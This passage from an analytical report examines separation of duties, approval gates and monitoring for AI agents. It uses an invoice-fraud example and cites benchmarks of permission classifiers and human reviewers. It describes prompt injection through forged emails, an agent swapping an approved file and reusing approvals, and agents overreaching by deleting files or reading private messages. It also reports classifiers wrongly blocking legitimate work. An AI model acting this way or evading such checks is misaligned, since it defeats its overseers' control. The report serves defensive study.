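3. Alice takes the role back.
4. Alice approves the cheque.

The software finds that two different people acted and that each was a treasurer at the time, so it issues the cheque. But both people used the same treasurer's authority.

A grant can also bring together roles that were meant to stay apart. If Alice may edit supplier records and Bob may pay invoices, Bob can do both once Alice lends him her role. A static separation rule prevents this only if it covers borrowed roles as well as permanent ones. Schaad's *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model* shows that software can find conflicts between delegations and separation rules.

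Even one dishonest person may be able to get around separation of duties if the software keeps no history. Wang and colleagues recount an example, also from Schaad, in which nobody may use two particular permissions on the same file, but the software checks only whether a person holds both at that moment. Someone who has both can lend one to a colleague while using the other, then swap them, and the colleague doesn't have to do anything.

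This kind of lending is routine with AI agents. Suppose the employee in the invoice example is allowed to both edit supplier records and pay invoices, and delegates the editing to the lookup agent and the paying to the payment agent. The employee controls both agents and could use them to commit the fraud without an accomplice, even though a list of accounts would show two delegates with separate duties.

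### Tracing authority to its source

Wang and colleagues define what it would take for delegation to be safe. Let *U* be a group of people, *t* a task, and *γ* the roles everyone holds at the start. Write can_complete(*t*, *U*, *D*, *γ*) if the group *U* can complete *t* when only the people in *D* may delegate. The system is secure if, for every task and every group,

can_complete(*t*, *U*, *U*, *γ*) ⇒ can_complete(*t*, *U*, ∅, *γ*).

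The definition requires that any group able to complete a task by delegating among its own members could also complete it without delegation. Alice and Bob violate this condition because the cheque needs two treasurers and, without delegation, only one of them is a treasurer. The definition allows a group to gain power from an outsider, as when a sick treasurer who isn't part of the plot lends Bob the role. It also doesn't prevent two dishonest treasurers from working together, since they don't need to delegate.

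A company can meet the definition by forbidding every delegation that could be dangerous. This doesn't require changing its other software, but it will also block many harmless delegations. For example, Bob might have wanted the treasurer's role for a different task.

Another approach is to wait until the task is finished, list everyone who took part or lent authority, and check whether those people could have completed it without delegating. If not, the system cancels the result. This check is NP-complete, so its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of steps, although Wang and colleagues point out that real tasks usually have few steps. In the invoice example, timing is a bigger concern than computation, because a bank may be unable to reverse a completed payment.

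In the third method, which Wang and colleagues prefer, anyone who performs a step must state which role they are using and whose it is. The software then applies the separation rule to the role's owner. When Bob prepares the cheque using Alice's role, the software treats Alice as having prepared it, so she can't approve it. Wang and colleagues proved that this method satisfies their definition, and it adds almost no computing time.

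The company can also choose a stricter version, which compares the people or agents who perform the steps as well as the owners of the authority. The table applies both versions to a rule that the party who changes a supplier's account can't also pay into it.

| Who changes the account | Who pays | Owners compared | Owners and performers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup agent, for the employee | Payment agent, for the employee | Refused | Refused |
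| Payment agent, for the employee | Payment agent, for the manager | Allowed | Refused |
| Lookup agent, for the employee | Payment agent, for the manager | Allowed | Allowed |

Wang and colleagues keep the looser version for flexibility. If a rule requires the same person to do two steps and that person has to leave halfway, a colleague with delegated authority can finish the job. The stricter version seems the better default for AI agents, because an attacker who tricks the payment agent in the middle row controls both steps, even though the agent's authority comes from two people.

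The model in this proof doesn't allow a delegate to pass authority on, so the owner is always one step away. In a chain of agents, software that looked back only one step would treat the payment agent as the source of the lookup agent's authority and overlook the employee. The delegation identifiers that Mishra and Sharad propose would let the software follow the whole chain. The search should stop at the people whom the rule is meant to keep apart. If it continued to the company, the ultimate source of all authority in the example, every pair of employees would look like one party.

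*Overlaying Governance* also requires a system to check each action an agent takes against both the agent's own identity and its inherited authority. The system cannot do this if agents impersonate their users.

### Agents that approve each other

Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that a person cannot approve their own request but agents can, "by routing through each other." If both agents work for the employee, checking the source of their authority will catch this. The check won't help if the second agent belongs to another department but treats the same forged email as genuine.

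Sandhu considered a similar problem in 1990, when companies were beginning to let programs make decisions such as whether to issue a cheque. Sandhu thought that companies should keep separate programs for preparing, approving and issuing cheques, and that no programmer should be able to modify all three. Some people argued instead that one program could do all the steps, provided its programmer wasn't also its user. By Sandhu's reasoning, whoever writes the payment agent's instructions should not also write the instructions for the agent that approves its payments.

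*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds separation into the software that runs the agents. No party that can create an effect may also authorise it. An agent can issue grants to the agents below it but never to itself. When an agent proposes a risky action, a second model reviews it. The reviewer has no tools, so it cannot carry out the action. If the two still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides, or the action is rejected by default if nobody is present. Because an action can go ahead without a person if both models think it is safe, Eisenach and colleagues treat the review as an extra precaution and rely on the agents' limited permissions as the real boundary.

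They also separate reading private data from sending data out. Suppose one agent can read a company's private files but has no internet access, while another can search the internet but has no access to the files. The first agent sends the second a question, padded to a fixed length of *k* bytes. Let *S* be the private files, *E* everything the second agent sends out, and *Z* the public information it reads. The amount that its traffic can reveal about the files is at most

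*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits,

no matter how many searches it makes. A question of 100 bytes could leak at most 800 bits. A single agent with both permissions could leak everything it read. The limit applies only if the agents have no other way to communicate, such as through the timing of their messages, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on how much they exchange.

The same idea can keep hostile instructions from reaching the lookup agent in the invoice example. A temporary agent with no permissions could read the supplier's email and answer only whether it reports a new account. A program would accept "yes", "no" or "unclear" and treat anything else as "unclear". A hidden instruction could still take over the temporary agent, but it could influence the lookup agent only through the choice of answer, which carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. The instruction could still turn a "no"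 into a false "yes", so someone would have to confirm the account with the supplier.

### Counting the parties an outcome needs

A system may require approval for one way of reaching an outcome but not for another. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separation by outcome. (This is Huihao Jing, not the Jing who wrote the paper on privileged agents.) It lists outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside an agent's workspace. For each one, it finds the groups of people and agents that could bring it about under the system's rules but would fail if any one member were removed.

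In one example, a case handler at a bank wants to compensate a client. If nobody has access to payments, no group can do it. If the handler gets access, the smallest group that can pay the client is {handler}. If the bank then requires a reviewer to approve each payment, the smallest group becomes {handler, reviewer}. Giving the handler access lets the system make a payment it couldn't make before, and requiring a reviewer raises the number of parties needed from one to two.

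Chen and colleagues applied this method to 599 outcomes in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The table shows some of the 13 configurations they tested. The average is the mean number of parties needed for each achievable outcome. Some of the counts are calculated from the paper's totals and averages.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One party | Two parties | Three parties | Average |
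|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, user or model approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |

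The first row covers two Codex modes, one in which the user approves requests and one in which another model does. In both, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need a second party. Full Access makes only two more outcomes achievable, but it removes all the separation, because the agent can bring about all 599 alone.

Despite its name, OpenCode's Plan mode lets its main agent bring about the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, without anyone's approval. The mode prevents the agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the agent can make the same changes in other ways or delegate to agents that have the editor. Gemini's Plan mode also blocks most of the alternatives, which leaves only 76 achievable outcomes.

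Adding agents doesn't necessarily add separation either. Chen and colleagues give each party a score to show this. For each outcome, the party gets 1 if it can act alone, ½ if the smallest group that includes it has two members, ⅓ if that group has three, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex needs the user's approval, its main agent scores

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

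The main agent scores 1.000 with Full Access. Under separation of duties, its score falls to 0.764 because it needs someone to approve its requests. If it then starts a copy of itself, the copy also scores 0.764, and the original's score doesn't change. Chen and colleagues call this replication, since another party can now do the same things independently.

If the payment agent in the invoice example starts fifty lookup agents that can all edit supplier records, an attacker can target all fifty and needs to trick only one. Requiring a manager to confirm each edit would separate editing from approval, however many lookup agents there were.

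A reviewer can also hold too much authority. In the Codex mode where a model approves requests, that model could cause 134 of the outcomes by itself. This is a good reason to give a reviewer no tools, as L3M does.

These counts show how many parties a system requires, but not how much protection it gives. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate party, even one that is careless or under the same control as the agent it reviews. They would also count the trusting payment agent as a second party to the invoice fraud. All outcomes carry equal weight, so deleting one file can count as much as leaking a password. If they overlooked an easier route, some outcomes need fewer parties than the table shows.

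### Testing a four-role design

Jing's paper tests what separation achieves against an agent that is trying to cause harm. The design has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. An executor rechecks the approval before carrying out an approved action, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate applies fixed rules, and the agent can't modify the gate, the rules or the log.

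Jing first tried telling three language models to require explicit approval for anything dangerous. They let through 78.1% of dangerous operations, if a request for confirmation counts as letting one through. When Jing repeated a case five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An instruction to seek approval is a poor substitute for an approval step that the model can't skip.

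The main benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. The headline results cover the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No controls | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks commands | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
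| Full four-role design | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| Full design in a sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on a program, such as which folders it can change. It applies no matter who approved the action, so it isn't a form of separation of duties. The gate and the other roles stopped 79 attacks that would have succeeded without controls, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. A company that adopted the four roles without the sandbox should expect a result closer to the 30.8%.

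The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing also ran many of the attacks in the real sandbox, where 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) succeeded. The close match is partly luck, because the model had predicted that five other attacks would succeed. Better evidence comes from running 88 attacks both with and without the sandbox. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only with the sandbox on.

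The full setup wrongly denied 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. The gate refused none of them, but it allowed work in some folders that the sandbox blocked. A company could probably avoid many of these denials by giving both the same list of allowed folders.

Jing counted every request for human approval as granted, in case the agent found a way to approve its own requests. The results therefore show what fixed rules and a sandbox can do without a second person. Rejecting some of the requests could only reduce the number of successful attacks. Counting every request as granted also helps explain why the full setup still permitted 23.0% of the openly dangerous actions. Jing did not test agents that collude.

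### What an approval must cover

Suppose a manager approves a $20,000 payment to a supplier at 9:00, and the lookup agent changes the supplier's account number at 9:14. If the approval specifies only the supplier and the amount, it is still valid that afternoon, and the money goes to the wrong account. To prevent this, the approval has to include the account number. If the approval can be used more than once, the payment agent could also send the $20,000 again the next day, and the log would show an approval for each payment.

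Both weaknesses appeared in early versions of Jing's system. The first version checked that the description of an action hadn't changed since its approval, but it didn't check the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace its contents. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

To fix this, the gate now records a hash of the file when it approves an action, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The gate and the executor both recalculate the hash before the file runs, and refuse if it doesn't match. None of the seven attempts worked after this change. On the 31 benchmark cases about tampering and reuse, checking the hash just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

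A later version blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for only one use raised this to 100%. The executor records that it has used an approval, since a separate program might fail and leave the approval valid. Jing found these faults by running attacks, after missing them when reviewing the design.

An approval should also cover anything else the result depends on. In L3M, a person can approve a file of instructions for building software. The approval contains a hash of that file, the files it includes and the scripts it runs, and any edit to them cancels the approval. The agent can't add instructions when it starts the build. Approval of a payment would similarly cover the invoice and the supplier's current bank details, so the edit at 9:14 would cancel the manager's approval from 9:00.

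Correcting a spelling mistake in the file cancels the approval, just as a malicious change would, and someone has to review the file again. Approval helps only if the approver understands what they are approving. Eisenach and colleagues therefore show people the effect of an action instead of the raw command. A manager should likewise see the old and new account numbers side by side, not just a request to "update supplier".

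### Delay, absence, emergencies and collusion

Separation of duties slows work down because the first party has to wait for the second. This delay matters more with agents, which can finish their part in seconds and may be working at night. Jing's gate treats silence as a refusal after a fixed time, and L3M rejects unresolved requests when nobody is available. Both choices are safe, but the work stops until morning. Most companies will therefore want to require a second approval only for high-risk actions.

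Staff are also absent for ordinary reasons such as lunch, holidays and strikes. Sandhu would let a supervisor prepare a voucher for a missing clerk, as long as the same supervisor doesn't then approve it. If no other supervisor is available, a returning clerk could take over responsibility for the preparation so that the supervisor can approve the voucher. This avoids starting again, but the same supervisor has then prepared and approved the voucher, so a second person has reviewed it only if the clerk checks it before accepting responsibility. Sandhu allows this flexibility because people who see security as a hindrance will find ways around it. The obvious way around dual authorization is for one approver to lend the other a password.

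Separation of duties is hardest for small teams. Suppose every payment needs two approvers, and a company has only two people who can approve, each away on 10% of working days, independently of the other. Both are present on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of days, so the company can't make payments on about one day in five. With four approvers, fewer than two are present on only 0.4% of days, but four people can form six pairs, and any of those pairs could agree to steal. A business with one employee can't separate duties internally, though it could ask an accountant or its bank to confirm unusual payments.

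In an emergency, waiting for a second person may do more harm than the misuse it would prevent. The NIST catalogue tells organisations to consider this risk when public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response. A company has to weigh the same risk when it sets up the emergency accounts that Microsoft recommends. It could require two people to open the safe that holds an account's key, but both would have to be reachable during an outage. If it lets one person act alone, the review that Microsoft advises after each use has to serve as the second check.

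Separation of duties doesn't stop people who cooperate to commit fraud. In Sandhu's example, fraud requires two clerks and a supervisor to work together, which is much harder to arrange than acting alone but still possible. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve actions, so that a dishonest employee can't count on having the same partner each time. Rotation doesn't work with only two approvers.

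Two agents can produce the same result as collusion without any agreement. A forged email that fools one agent may well fool another that runs on the same model and reads the same email. A company that uses an agent as the second party should therefore give it different evidence. For a change of bank details, that could be the supplier's answer when someone calls the number already on file.

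## Does a second approver catch bad actions?

Requiring a second approval doesn't ensure that the approver will notice a problem. If a manager approves every change of bank details without reading it, the company has followed its rule, but the fraud in the invoice example still goes through. AuthorityLens would still count that manager as a second party. To know how well the approval works, the company has to measure the approver's recall and false-positive rate, as it would for a detector.

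### How often people refuse

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But about 62% of users have at some point reduced the number of prompts they see by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. People who review yearly lists of permissions also tend to approve nearly everything.

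Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many bad commands people catch. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

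Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model that labels each action as allowed or blocked) takes the user's place. The remaining counts in the table are derived from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

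The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, refusing 5% of them compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

People also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, but the drop is what one would expect if approving becomes a habit. The classifier's rate stayed the same as sessions went on.

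The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers may also have been less careful than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work, so manual sessions may have offered more chances to do serious harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when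 a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Why the classifier's miss rate varies so much

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported less favorable figures in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overreached while trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

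These rates reflect a deliberate compromise between missing overreach and blocking ordinary actions. A fast first check missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic added a slower second check of the actions the first one blocked, which removed most of the false alarms but let more overreach through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

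An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher miss rate. It used 128 requests for routine computer administration, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", many of them deliberately vague. Each simulated system contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Of the 142 actions that affected a forbidden item, 115 (81%) went ahead. Some of these never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

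The results differ partly because the tests used different definitions of a miss. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The August test used obviously dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues compared each action with a fixed list of permitted items and counted any departure as bad, even if it would have done little damage.

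The mix of tasks matters just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 10% of obvious overreach and 80% of ambiguous overreach. It will miss 17% of cases in a sample where nine in ten are obvious, and 80% in a sample where all are ambiguous. Ji and colleagues make the same point when they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the workloads are so different. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had also warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was unclear.

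Some of the ambiguous requests may have been impossible to judge correctly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the bad actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own.

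When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the bad actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The table shows the results for Claude Code.

| Test | Bad actions | Missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, March, real sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
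| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, rules stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

The last two rows make the comparison look more precise than it is, because the checker's answers vary from run to run. In three passes over the same 24 bad actions, with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The added rules also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions seldom are. Even so, the improvement was large for all three products. When the agents redid the tasks from the start with the rules included, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

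Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for a lack of clear rules. In Codex and Qwen Code, it missed slightly more bad actions than the usual checker. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, blocks of legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

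A second approver, human or machine, also can't tell from an instruction to "keep the supplier records up to date" whether the lookup agent may replace an account number. If the instruction is "Change bank details only after an employee has phoned the supplier", the approver can check whether the call was made.

### Can a model be the independent second party?

A model used as the second approver doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, but it may make the same mistake as the agent it is checking. In all three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and its checker came from the same developer, and in Qwen Code they were the same model.

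Models from different developers share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be more independent.

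Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.391, this gives 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 on these items and between 4 and 5 on two other sets. People are therefore more independent of one another than these models were, though not fully independent.

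The effect on a pair of reviewers is easy to calculate. Suppose each misses a share *m* of bad actions, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product data for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With those correlations, both reviewers would miss 12.5% of bad actions if they came from the same family and 9.4% if they came from different families. Choosing a reviewer from another developer therefore helps, but it achieves only about a third of the reduction from 12.5% to 4% that independent errors would give. These correlations come from labelling tasks and may differ for approvals.

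Models acting as judges can also favour answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of models compared answers to general questions. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The comparison keeps the answers fixed, so a family doesn't look biased merely because its answers are good. Familiarity seems to explain part of the bias, since the judges tended to prefer text that was easy for them to predict.

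The bias isn't universal. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) found no sign that a GPT judge favoured answers written by GPT models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which one Claude model strongly preferred its own answers on programming questions but disfavoured them on medical ones. A company would have to test its own pair of models on the kinds of requests it handles.

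How an action is presented to a reviewer may matter more than who made the reviewer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A company can avoid most of this bias by starting a new conversation for every review.

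Anthropic goes further and removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also removes the results of the agent's tool calls, because they may contain hidden hostile instructions. But those results can also contain information the classifier needs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, some commands identified a job only by number, and the job's owner appeared only in earlier results. When given the rules but not the results, a range of models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% when they were given both.

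A reviewing model that sees only the lookup agent's edit also can't tell whether the supplier asked for the change, so it needs a record of the phone call to the supplier. With that record, clear rules and a separate conversation, the model can be a useful second check, but it shouldn't count as a fully independent party.

### Making human approval more than a habit

Reducing the number of requests is an obvious way to reduce fatigue, and Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default. But people don't automatically pay more attention when there are fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had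 asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

People who decided on every action stopped 60% of the overreach. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the user. This raised the share of overreach among the user's requests to seven in ten, yet people stopped only 54% of it. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average and stopped about 40% of the overreach.

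The standing rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Some of that gap is because people who chose "never" didn't receive those requests, but the group with standing rules also let more overreach through overall. Yan's study can't show whether fewer requests help over a long day, since 18 decisions are probably too few to tire anyone.

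The content of a request has a clearer effect on whether the approver catches a bad action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that poor user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual commands. Plans are easier to understand, though users may also disagree with them more often.

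*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a second approver catches bad actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

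Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts with a summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

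Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The summary seems to have helped further, but its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, and the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It also saved about five seconds per decision. Reviewers with the summary still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though unsafe requests were far more common than they would be at work.

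A summary can also mislead if the software that produces it misses something. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to produce these summaries, and it detected 89% of 120 violations, so reviewers would have had no warning of the other 11%.

For the invoice payment, a good request might read: "Pay $20,000 to an account that the lookup agent entered at 9:14 today. Nobody has confirmed the account with the supplier. The bank may be unable to reverse the payment." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that requests state whether the action can be undone.

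A company could plant test cases to check whether its approvers are reading the requests. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is a workable way to measure attention, but not that it improves attention. The nearest evidence on improvement comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people worked with agents that attackers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Over 90% of those who perceived the risk said the experience had made them more cautious, but these self-reports are much weaker evidence than catching a later attack would be.

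The company could occasionally send a manager a fake request to change bank details, set up so that approving it would change nothing. It would need a fair number of these to estimate the manager's recall, because even if the manager caught 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The company could also mix in legitimate changes that look odd, to check whether the manager was just refusing anything unusual.

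There is less evidence for rotating approvers. NIST recommends rotation to make collusion harder, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that approvers should hand over before they have seen dozens of requests. But none of these experiments tested whether a fresh approver catches more bad actions, and a newcomer may know less about what is normal for a particular supplier.

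Hossain and colleagues didn't test extra time on its own either. Their reviewers took longer when they had more to read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of information. Pressure to finish probably matters too, since *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of trust. A manager who gets blamed for every late payment has a strong reason to approve. The company can reduce that pressure by asking for approval well before the due date and by letting the manager hold a payment without proof of fraud while someone phones the supplier.

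## When should an action be blocked for approval, and when only watched?

A company can't carefully review every action its people and agents take before approving it, so it has to let most go ahead and rely on monitoring to find the bad ones. This works when someone can notice misuse and stop it before it has done most of its harm.

Suppose a thief uses the lookup agent's credential to copy 10,000 invoices at 100 an hour, which would take 100 hours. If an alert arrives after five hours and someone revokes the credential an hour later, the thief gets 600 invoices and the other 94% stay private. But if a bank transfer becomes final in ten seconds, a six-hour response saves nothing. In general, if harm grows steadily over a time *T*, detection takes *d* and the response takes *r*, monitoring can prevent at most this share of it:

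1 − (*d* + *r*) / *T*.

If *d* + *r* is longer than *T*, monitoring prevents nothing.

Sometimes a company can slow the harm instead of adding an approver. In their draft standard for protecting AI models, Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, to prevent theft even if other defences fail. At an assumed limit of one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave. Similarly, the company in the invoice example could hold the first payment to any new account for three days.

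### Weighing approval against monitoring

Approval is worth requiring if the loss it prevents, beyond what monitoring would prevent anyway, is greater than its cost:

*b* × *a* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *K*.

- *b* is the base rate of misuse among such actions.
- *a* is the share of bad actions that the approver stops.
- *s* is the share of the loss that monitoring would avert. It equals the detector's recall multiplied by the share of the loss that someone can still prevent or recover when the response comes.
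- *L* is the loss from one bad action if nobody intervenes.
- *K* is the cost of one approval, including delay and legitimate actions wrongly refused.

Reversibility and detection delay both affect *s*. If a transfer can't be reversed and nobody notices it until the next day, *s* is close to zero however good the detector is.

Frequency matters because it affects the other quantities, even though doubling the number of actions would by itself double both the benefit and the burden of approval. An approver who gets 200 requests a day will read each one less carefully, which lowers *a*, and a queue of waiting work raises *K*. Very common actions also tend to have a low base rate, because nearly all of them are routine.

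The table applies the rule to four actions from the invoice example. The figures are invented, except for the 0.2% for bank details, which is the base rate from the earlier example of 10,000 changes to supplier records.

| Action | *b* | *L* | *s* | *a* | Benefit of approval | *K* | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Read an invoice | 0.001% | $500 | 50% | 50% | Under 1 cent | $5 | Watch |
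| Pay a known supplier | 0.01% | $20,000 | 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $5 | Watch |
| Change bank details | 0.2% | $20,000 | 6% | 90% | $34 | $25 | Approve |
| Grant payment rights to another agent | 0.2% | $200,000 | 30% | 50% | $140 | $25 | Approve |

Reading invoices is the easiest case. A single invoice reveals little, and the agents may read hundreds a day. The danger is a bulk leak, so the company should limit how many invoices each agent can read in an hour and send an alert when an agent reaches the limit.

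A known supplier will usually return an overpayment or credit it to the next invoice. With these figures, approval becomes worthwhile only for payments above $200,000. The company would need to apply that limit to the total paid to a supplier over some period, or a dishonest delegate could split a large payment into small ones. A supplier should also count as known only if the company has paid into the same account before. On the afternoon of the fraud, the supplier's name is familiar but the account is new to the company.

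A bad change to a supplier's bank details does no harm until the next payment, after which the bank may recover only a tenth of the money. A detector with 60% recall that responds a day late so prevents only about 6% of the loss. The approver in the table stops 90% of bad changes because the $25 pays for a phone call to the supplier.

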